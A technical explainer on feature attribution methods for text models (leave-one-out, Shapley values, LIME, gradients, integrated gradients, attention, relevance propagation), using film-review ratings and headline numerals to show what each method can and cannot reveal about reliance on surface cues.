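# Feature attribution for text models: what it can and cannot say about reliance on numbers and other surface cues

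## What does it mean for a text model to rely on a number?

Feature attribution methods score each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to the model's output. For a text model, the parts are usually words or pieces of words, and the scores are usually shown by highlighting the text, with the strongest colour on the highest-scoring pieces. Developers use these highlights for debugging. They hope to see when a model does very well on its tests for a bad reason, such as a number in the text that reveals the answer.

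Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, use a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Some reviewers end with a score such as "7/10". In one example, the classifier labelled a review full of praise as positive, but labelled it as negative when the only change was from "7/10" to "4/10".

A harder case is a model that predicts how many readers will click on a headline, where some headlines contain numerals ("9 photos that..."). If the model relies on the numerals, an editor may want to put them in more headlines, but the model's reliance doesn't show that this would bring more clicks.

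### From text to probability

A text classifier gives a text one of a fixed set of labels. A language model computes how probable each possible next or missing word is, given the surrounding words. Developers often build a classifier by training a language model further on labelled examples. Much of the research on attribution does this with BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), which are small models by today's standards. Developers can also skip the extra training and ask a general-purpose model the question in words. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) includes a test of this sort, which asks commercial language models which of two headlines for the same story got the higher click rate.

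A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a group of digits. Tokenizers vary considerably in how they handle numbers. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, describes one scheme that cuts runs of digits into groups of three and then looks up each group in a fixed vocabulary. In this scheme, "username12345" becomes "username", "1", "23" and "45" because the vocabulary lacks "123".

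*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that the number 10 is one token in Llama-3 and two in Gemma and Qwen (all openly available model families). If the slash is a separate token, "7/10" is therefore three tokens in Llama-3 ("7", "/", "10") and four in the others ("7", "/", "1", "0"). Tokenization can also differ within a family. Early Llama models split every number into single digits, while newer ones have a token for every number of up to three digits, as *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes. Longer numbers can be split in unintuitive places. *TokEval* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, which would split the year 2014 into "201" and "4".

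Attribution methods score individual tokens, and no single token stands for "seven out of ten". The credit for a rating therefore has to spread over three or four tokens, each of which may look unimportant. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) makes the related point that the four words in "3 out of 10" are a sign of a negative review only when they appear together in that order, so the "3" alone is not a sign of one.

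The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) whose values it learned in training. Everything after that is arithmetic. For a text with embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the arithmetic ends in a logit $f_c(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for each label $c$, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. In a two-label classifier like the ones that Bastings and colleagues used, the sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability:

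$$p(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f_c}}$$

With more labels, a function called softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to one.

The sigmoid curve is nearly flat at both ends, so the same change in logit can produce a large or small change in probability. Suppose that deleting "7/10" lowers the logit for "positive" by 2. If the logit started at 6, the probability falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%, but if it started at 1, the probability falls from 73% to 27% and the label flips. The same rating can therefore look more or less important depending on whether a method computes its scores from logits or probabilities.

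### A score for every token

Attribution methods all give each token a score, but they define "contribution" in substantially different ways. Bastings and colleagues ran four common methods on the same sentence and the same BERT sentiment classifier. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected the classifier of tying famous names to a label could have found evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

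Such a score also applies to only one text. "7/10" may have decided the output for one lukewarm review even if the model hardly uses ratings elsewhere. Learning about the model's general behaviour requires pooling many texts. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes ranking the tokens in each text of a test set, counting which ones often rank near the top, and then altering the texts to check whether those tokens affect the output. The result depends on which texts are chosen, so a pool of reviews without ratings cannot reveal anything about how the model uses ratings.

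### Surface cues, spurious cues and shortcuts

A surface cue is a feature visible in the wording or form of a text, such as a numeral, a negation, a question mark or the text's length. It is spurious when it correlates with the label in the training data but not in the task the model is meant to do.

Negation is the standard example of a surface cue in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the datasets, words like "nobody" and "never" often appear in examples labeled "contradiction". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that this is probably because crowd workers asked to write a contradicting sentence often just negated the one they were given. In toxicity data, identity words can be surface cues. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017),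 in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments in their Wikipedia data but in only 0.5% of all comments, and early classifiers trained on that data gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

Cues like these can predict the answer surprisingly well. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, which should make the task impossible. It got 67% right on SNLI, a widely used inference dataset, where always guessing the most common label gets 34%. Sentence length alone was a useful cue, since half of the second sentences with at least 12 tokens were labeled "neutral". Feature attribution is poorly suited to detecting reliance on length, because length doesn't belong to any particular token that could be highlighted.

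A shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from a spurious cue and that fails when the data change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but failed when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned to use the object's location and ignore its shape. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so a network could do well on it using either location or shape.

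A model is sometimes right to use a suspicious-looking cue. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) separate two properties of a cue. Its probability of necessity is the chance that a text's true label would change if something else replaced the cue. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to a text with a different label would change that text's true label to this one. The word "Titanic" in a film review is low on both, and a good classifier should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model has to take it into account and goes wrong only if it neglects the rest of the sentence.

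Whether a rating in a film review is a spurious cue depends on the task. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call ratings artifacts, their word for spurious cues, assuming that the task is to infer sentiment from prose that does not state the answer. If the task is just to find out whether the reviewer liked the film, it is sensible for a model to use the rating, and the fault is in ignoring the rest of the review.

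### Three claims about a cue

"The model relies on numerals, so numerals matter" runs together claims that need quite different evidence.

The claim about the data is that texts with the cue carry a certain label more often than texts without it. One can establish this by counting, without training a model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MultiNLI, another large inference dataset, the word "never" goes with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, meaning the odds of that label are almost three times as high when the word is present as when it is absent.

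A trained model uses a cue if its output changes when the cue changes and the rest of the text stays the same. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tests BERT's use of cues on a task where the model reads a short argument and picks which of two background assumptions supports it. BERT reached 77% in its best run, three points below untrained people. In 64% of the examples, only one of the two assumptions contained "not", and picking that one was right 61% of the time. The 64% and 61% figures describe the data. To test the model, Niven and Kao trained BERT on the assumptions alone, and it still scored as high as 71%. When they added a mirrored copy of every test example, so that each cue word appeared equally often in right and wrong assumptions, BERT's best result fell to 53%, where chance is 50%. This is strong evidence that BERT used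 cue words in the assumptions, though it does not isolate "not" from the others.

The claim about the world is that changing the cue would change the outcome the model is meant to predict. Testing this requires intervening in the world, and headlines are one of the few areas where this has been done on a large scale. Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy showed different headlines for the same article to random groups of visitors. According to *LOLA* (2024), visitors saw the headline, sometimes with an image, but not the article, so the article's content could not affect the clicks. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) uses 417 of these tests, each comparing a question headline with a non-question headline, to estimate the effect of the question form from the difference in click rates. However, Upworthy randomized whole headlines, and an editor who rewrites a headline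 as a question may change other words as well, so the estimate may include the effects of those changes. A comparison of headlines with and without numerals would have the same limitation.

A pattern can be associated with a label in the training data without the model relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model remove a suspected cue from a text while keeping its meaning, had another check the edit, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. They tested ten patterns associated with a label in MultiNLI. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, and RoBERTa was unaffected by patterns associated with contradiction that BERT relied on. Both models had trained on the same data, so counting how often the patterns occurred with each label could not have revealed this difference.

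The same procedure confirmed no cues in sentiment classification. This seems at odds with the "7/10" review, since one of the two sentiment datasets was the IMDB film reviews that Ross and colleagues also used. A null result like this covers only the cues and models tested, and rules out only effects large enough to detect.

The claim about the model can also be true while the claim about the world is false. Changing "7/10" to "4/10" changes the classifier's verdict but not the reviewer's opinion of the film. It is easier to confuse the two claims with headlines because of confounders, which are factors that influence both the cue and the outcome. For example, a site's editors might put numerals mainly on light stories about animals and celebrities, which get plenty of clicks anyway. A model trained on the site's records could learn to predict clicks well by using numerals, yet adding a numeral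 to a headline about pension law might do nothing. The reverse can happen too. If every headline in the training data contained a numeral, the model could learn nothing from their presence, even if readers liked them.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A highlight on "7/10" is a claim about the model, and it can be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. People tend to confuse the two when they judge an explanation.

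Someone who looks at a highlighted review can only compare the highlights with how they would have judged the review themselves. If "outstanding" and "fun" are highlighted, the explanation looks right, even if the classifier ignored both words and used the score at the end. A developer who already suspects that the classifier relies on ratings would instead find a highlighted "7/10" convincing, whether or not the classifier used it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they object to scoring explanations against the words that human annotators consider important.

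Showing that people work better with the explanations also doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The danger is clearest when someone acts on the supposed reasons. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than with no explanation.

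They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always misrepresent the model's behavior on some input, and finding one such input proves little. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given kind of text.

How to measure faithfulness remains open, and most definitions have stayed informal. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a stricter one with two conditions. "Agreement" requires the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens to the output under a stated family of changes to the input. "Validity" requires the model's training to have covered inputs altered in that way. A classifier that wasn't trained on reviews with missing words may react to the unfamiliar text as much as to the loss of the rating. The definition also ties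 faithfulness to particular changes, so scores that correctly predict the effect of deleting "7/10" may still fail to predict the effect of changing it to "4/10".

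## How do attribution methods turn a prediction into scores for words?

Attribution methods score each token in one of two ways. Some change the text, run the model again and measure how much the output changes, which requires only the model's outputs. Others trace the arithmetic inside the model, usually with calculus, which requires the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). In the formulas below, $f$ is the output a developer wants to explain, such as the logit or probability of a label.

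### Deleting one token at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes a token, runs the model on what remains and takes the difference:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without token $i$. If removing "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60, "superb" scores 0.35. The score measures only how much the output falls when that token alone is missing.

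Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a version of this on sentiment classifiers. They measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. Some words got negative scores, meaning that removing them made the correct label more probable. In the positive sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", the word "skip" scored −0.83. Lists of such words are useful for debugging because they show where a classifier relies on a word's usual sentiment and misses the context.

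Leave-one-out fails when a text contains two redundant cues. If the model can make the same prediction from either cue alone, deleting one of them doesn't change the prediction.

### A rating and a word of praise

Suppose a review contains a rating ("9/10") and a word of praise ("superb"), each treated as a single unit. A classifier outputs 1 if it labels the review positive and 0 otherwise. An "either" classifier outputs 1 when at least one of the two cues is present, and a "both" classifier does so only when both are.

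For the "either" classifier, deleting the rating leaves the praise, so the output stays at 1 and the rating scores 1 − 1 = 0. The praise scores 0 for the same reason. By these scores, neither cue mattered, though deleting both would change the label. For the "both" classifier, deleting either cue drops the output to 0, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although the two cues together only raised the output from 0 to 1.

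Shapley values divide the credit differently. They come from game theory, where they are a way to split a group's earnings fairly among its members. Applied to text, the method starts from an empty text and adds the tokens one at a time, crediting each token with the change in output at the moment it joins. The credit depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. With two cues there are only two orders, and the results for the rating are:

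| Classifier | Credit if the rating comes first | Credit if it comes second | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both cues are needed | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The praise gets the same scores as the rating, so the Shapley values are identical for the two classifiers. Scores of 1/2 and 1/2 therefore don't show whether removing the rating would flip the label, which it would for the "both" classifier but not for the "either" classifier. Leave-one-out scores do show this, but they are 0 for both cues in the "either" classifier, the same as for words that have no effect. Computing both kinds of score helps. A leave-one-out score of 0 with a Shapley value of 1/2 points to a redundant cue, while a word with no effect gets 0 from both methods.

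*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with unequal cues. Its imaginary model returns 0.7 if a review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 if it contains neither. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". These scores would fit a model that needs both words to reach 0.7, but here "nice" is enough by itself.

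They compare Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets. A minimal sufficient subset is a set of words that gives the same output when all other words are removed, and from which no word can be dropped. In their example, it contains only "nice". These subsets also distinguish the two rating classifiers. The "either" classifier has two such sets, each with one cue, while the "both" classifier has one set containing the pair. Many programs return only one set even when there are several, so a developer might see only "superb" and wrongly conclude that the rating couldn't have decided the label. The sets also leave out words that cancel. For a beer review that praises the appearance and the smell but not the taste, Camburu and colleagues' example model adds up the three verdicts. The good smell and the bad taste cancel exactly, so the minimal set contains only "amazing" and "appearance".

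### Shapley values for a whole text

For a text with a set $N$ of $n$ tokens, the Shapley value of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP method on this formula. They prove that, among explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. First, the scores plus a base value sum to the model's output. Second, an absent feature scores zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score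 does not go down. Leave-one-out lacks the first property, as the totals of 0 and 2 above show.

The proof takes $v(S)$ as given, but most of the problems come from defining it. A model can't read a text with gaps, so something has to fill them. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's average output over the possible values of the other tokens, given the tokens in $S$. This definition can give credit to a word that the model ignores.

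Suppose a classifier uses only the rating and outputs 1 if it is high and 0 otherwise. Half of all reviews have high ratings, but 90% of those with the word "superb" do. The average output is 0.5 across all reviews, 0.9 across those that contain "superb", and 1 across those with a high rating, whether or not they contain the word. "Superb" therefore gets 0.4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2, and the rating's is 0.3. The 0.2 comes entirely from a correlation in the data. Lundberg and Lee also describe a simpler calculation that assumes the features are independent, which amounts to filling in the missing tokens without regard to the known ones. "Superb" then gets 0 and the rating gets 0.5, which describes the classifier better. However, this calculation requires running the model on some very strange texts, such as rave reviews with a rating of 2/10.

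The exact formula also takes far too much computation for most texts, because the number of subsets doubles with each token. A sentence of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets. Researchers therefore have to estimate Shapley values for a text from a sample of its subsets.

### LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is another way to learn from a sample of damaged texts. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it for classifiers of any kind. LIME makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present:

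$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is in the copy and 0 if it isn't. The fitted weights $w_i$ are the scores. To find them, LIME minimizes the squared error, counting copies that resemble the original more heavily:

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$D$ is a distance between the copy and the original text, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's importance decreases with distance. LIME also limits how many words can have a nonzero weight, so that a person can understand the result.

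A rating and a word of praise allow only four possible copies. If LIME weights all four equally, it gives each cue 1/2 for both classifiers, as Shapley values do. If $\sigma$ is instead so small that the empty copy gets almost no weight, the scores approach those of leave-one-out.

With equal weighting, the linear model is off by 1/4 on every copy for both classifiers, because neither classifier adds up separate contributions. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can measure this error and show it alongside the explanation, which is especially worthwhile for ratings, where the meaning comes from a combination of tokens.

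LIME makes its copies at random, so a second run can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. LIME's original version for text also records only whether a word is present, not where it appears. So if the software splits "7/10" at the slash, the "10" in the rating and the "10" in "I left after 10 minutes" share one score.

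Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression produces Shapley values if the copies are weighted in a particular way. In this method, called Kernel SHAP, a copy with $|z|$ of the $n$ tokens gets the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

With four tokens, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 1/4 to a copy that keeps one or three of them and 1/8 to a copy that keeps two. A nearly empty text therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME gives more weight to nearly complete texts. The empty text and the full text have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the true output for both. For texts of ordinary length, Kernel SHAP also has to work from a sample of the possible copies.

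### Gradients

A developer who has the model's weights can avoid these reruns by computing gradients. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f$ has one entry for each number in the embedding of token $i$. Each entry gives the rate at which the output would change if that number changed slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds the gradients for all tokens in one pass backward from the output.

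*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) was an early paper that used gradients to score words. It approximates the model near the given text with a linear function and measures importance by the absolute size of the slopes. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) describes the highest-scoring words as those that need to change least to change the output most.

The gradient has hundreds of numbers per token, and a highlight needs one. There are several ways to get it, and they can disagree completely. Suppose that embeddings had only four numbers, and that a token has the gradient (3, −3, 1, −1) and the embedding (1, 1, 0, 2). The mean of the gradient is 0. The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values, is 8. The L2 norm, which is the length of the vector, is about 4.5. The fourth option, called gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the embedding number by number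 and adds up the results:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

Here gradient times input is 3 − 3 + 0 − 2 = −2. So the mean gives the token no importance, the norms give it a lot, and gradient times input counts it against the label.

The mean is hard to defend because positive and negative slopes cancel, even if the model is very sensitive to both. The norms measure how strongly the output could respond to a small change in the token's embedding, but not whether the token counts for or against the label. Gradient times input estimates how much the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero. For a linear model the estimate is exact, and it equals the leave-one-out score if "leaving out" means setting the embedding to zero. For other models it assumes that the slope stays the same as the embedding shrinks.

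This helps to explain why Bastings and colleagues got conflicting scores for "eastwood". The L2 norm of the gradient gave the highest score, while gradient times input and LIME gave the lowest. A token that pushes strongly against the label can rank highest under a norm and lowest under a method that keeps the sign.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

The slope at one point can be very misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable:

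$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

Suppose a model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its only input, $x$, goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though the output would fall from 1 to 0 if $x$ were 0. This is called saturation. The same may happen in a classifier when a text already contains so much praise that one more or one fewer compliment makes no difference to the output.

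Their solution, integrated gradients, is to add up the gradients along the whole way from a baseline to the input. With a baseline $b$, the score of token $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text. In the example, $x$ moves from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

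This is no accident. Integrated gradients have a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(b)$$

With an exact integral, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of that difference, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise developers to check the total and add steps if the error is too large.

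Completeness doesn't solve the problem of the rating and the praise. Let $r$ and $p$ represent the rating and the praise, each ranging from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The function $r + p - rp$ then behaves like the "either" classifier and $rp$ like the "both" classifier. At the full review, where $r = p = 1$, the gradient for the rating is $1 - p = 0$ in the first case and $p = 1$ in the second, matching leave-one-out. Integrated gradients from the empty review average $1 - \alpha$ in the first case and $\alpha$ in the second, and both averages are 1/2. Any complete method that treats the two cues alike must also give each one 1/2, because the output rises by 1 in both cases and the two equal scores must add up to that rise.

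Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 for both and an input of $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients give $x_1$ all the credit because it is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

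Completeness can also fail in practice. Some large language models, called mixtures of experts, use a router to send each token to a few of many subnetworks. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) ran integrated gradients on one such model and compared the total of the scores with the actual change in output. The typical gap was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. As the input moves from the baseline to the text, the router switches subnetworks, which makes the output jump in ways the gradient does not capture. When Nguyen made the router keep the choices it had made for the real text, the gap at 200 steps fell to 17%. Developers who use integrated gradients on these models should therefore check that the scores add up to the change in output.

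### Attention weights

Many language models contain an attention mechanism, which computes weights that add up to one and uses them to mix information from different positions in the text. These weights look like importance scores, and people have often used them that way.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against treating attention weights as explanations. They studied classifiers with a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, followed by one attention layer. If attention shows what matters, its weights should rank words much as gradients and leave-one-out do. On the IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation was only about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In a simpler network that doesn't mix neighbouring words before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients was about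 0.65. A likely reason for the difference is that the recurrent network's output at each word also carries information about the words around it.

Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste", but very different weights that highlighted "was" led to essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random moved the output by a median of 0.006. They argued that if both sets of weights lead to the same answer, it is misleading to show either one as the reason.

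Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not this second argument. The parts of a model that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of it, so weights set by hand don't belong to any real model. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each review. They had an average of 179 tokens to weight and only a single number to match, so it isn't surprising that they found some. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

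They proposed their own tests, the first of which made all attention weights equal. On a news classification task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also measured how much the weights vary between training runs with different random seeds. They then trained whole models to give the same predictions with different attention, and succeeded, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they gave various weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the models trained to attend differently. On one of the medical tasks, however, those alternative weights did as well as the originals.

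Wiegreffe and Pinter made a good case that trained attention contains information about which words are useful for a task. But this doesn't show that a particular prediction depended on the word with the largest weight, and the weak correlations, which they found convincing, are evidence against assuming that it did. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier used "7/10" needs evidence about that particular prediction.

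Both papers used recurrent networks with one attention layer. BERT and most current language models are transformers, which have many layers, each with several sets of attention weights. A method called attention rollout combines these weights by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that rollout leaves out the content that the attention weights are applied to, the other computations in each layer, and the connections that carry information past the attention mechanism.

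### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) tries to account for everything. It starts with the output and passes it backward through the network, dividing it at each neuron among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ added to neuron $j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ has to pass on. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs get 6 and 2. A small extra term in the denominator prevents division by zero. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for the share that this extra term and the network's constant terms absorb. The token scores therefore add up to roughly the output.

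Attention complicates this because it multiplies attention weights by content vectors, known as values, and both depend on the text. One variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and passes all the relevance to the values. Another, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the two and traces the weights' share back to the tokens that produced them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early LRP software for transformers also skipped the blocks between attention layers.

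You et al. found that splitting relevance in half at each multiplication makes the scores depend on the order of the arithmetic, even when the output is the same. If a model computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying the first two inputs first, the third input gets 12 and the others get 6 each. If it multiplies the last two first, the first input gets 12. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. They confirmed the effect in a small attention network without softmax and suspect that it also occurs in standard attention. On BERT sentiment classifiers, CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out than the other variant did, even though CP-LRP ignores part of the mechanism.

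### Choices that change the scores

Some settings matter as much as the choice of method, and software usually fills them in by default.

One choice is whether to explain the logit or the probability. In a two-label classifier with probability $p$, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$. That factor is the same for every token in a text, so it changes the size of the scores but not the ranking of the tokens. The factor is about 0.2 when the logit is 1 and 0.0025 when the logit is 6. Averaging probability-based scores over many reviews therefore gives very little weight to reviews classified with high confidence. Leave-one-out rankings don't change either, since a lower logit always means a lower probability. Integrated gradients combine gradients from many points with different factors, so their rankings can change. They were the only gradient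 method for which Bastings and colleagues saw a clear effect.

The difference is bigger for a language model choosing among a whole vocabulary. Nguyen used integrated gradients to rank a prompt's tokens by their effect on the logit of the model's next token, and then by their effect on that token's probability. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.62.

The baseline is also a choice. By completeness, the scores only explain the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a zero vector for text, partly because unimportant words tend to have small embeddings after training. Other options are the embedding of a mask, padding, or "unknown word" token. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 95% probability of being positive, but gives 50% to the zero baseline and 80% to a row of mask tokens. Then the scores add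 up to 45 percentage points with the zero baseline and 15 with the mask tokens. Neither baseline is a text that anyone would write, so there is no obvious reason to trust the classifier's output for either.

For numbers, the most important choice is how to remove them. Suppose a review ends in "7/10" and a classifier gives it a 90% probability of being positive. Deleting the rating might lower this to 85%, masking it to 80%, and changing it to "4/10" to 20%, so the rating's score would be 0.05, 0.10 or 0.70. All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. Deletion tests whether the classifier needed a rating to make its prediction, while replacement tests whether the prediction depends on the rating's value. Replacing 7 with 9 could even produce a negative score, so it makes sense to try several numbers. In a headline such as "9 photos that...", changing 9 to 7 tests only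 the value. Testing whether the presence of a numeral matters requires deleting it or writing "some photos".

As Bastings and colleagues note, masking may also make a BERT classifier react unpredictably, because the mask token doesn't occur in the later training that turns BERT into a classifier.

Deleting single tokens can give misleading scores for numbers. In a model that splits 10 into "1" and "0", deleting the first token of "10/10" leaves "0/10". The program records this as the effect of removing a token, although the deletion has turned the best possible rating into the worst. Methods also divide credit among a rating's tokens differently. If a classifier needs all three of "7", "/" and "10", leave-one-out gives each token the full score, while Shapley values give each a third. Treating the whole rating as one unit is usually better. Perturbation methods allow this, and it reduces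 the number of model runs.

### Access and cost

The table shows what each method requires for a text of $n$ tokens. A forward pass computes the output once, and a backward pass computes gradients or relevance.

| Method | What the user needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Outputs | $n + 1$ forward passes |
| LIME | Outputs | Typically hundreds or thousands of forward passes |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | $2^n$ forward passes |
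| Sampled Shapley values | Outputs | About $n$ forward passes per sampled order |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs | One forward pass per sampled copy |
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | Usually 20–300 forward and backward passes |
| Attention weights | The model's internal values | One forward pass |
| Relevance propagation | Weights | One forward and one modified backward pass |

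Nearly all of this takes little compute for a small classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a simple classifier's prediction, which took under three seconds on a laptop. For a large language model, explaining a prediction on a 179-token review takes 180 runs with leave-one-out and perhaps thousands with LIME.

People who use a commercial model through its provider's interface generally don't have the weights, so they can't use gradients, integrated gradients or relevance propagation. They can still change the text. If the interface returns probabilities, leave-one-out works as usual. If it returns only an answer, users can detect small effects only by repeating the question many times and counting the answers. Removing whole sentences or phrases takes fewer runs than removing single tokens. Someone who already suspects that the rating affects the prediction doesn't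 need scores for the other words, since comparing the review with and without the rating takes two runs.

For an open model, the methods that use one backward pass need the least computation. Relevance propagation used to require separate rules for each model design. It has become much more practical for large models because, as *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes, standard software can compute it as a modified version of gradient times input. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version that avoids much of the need for separate rules by working directly on the record of operations that such software keeps. Integrated gradients are feasible but slower. Nguyen ran them on a model with 7 billion parameters using a single graphics processor, but limited computing resources restricted the work to 120 short questions, and to 60 for the experiment that varied the number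 of steps.

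## What did explanations of film-review classifiers show about numerical ratings?

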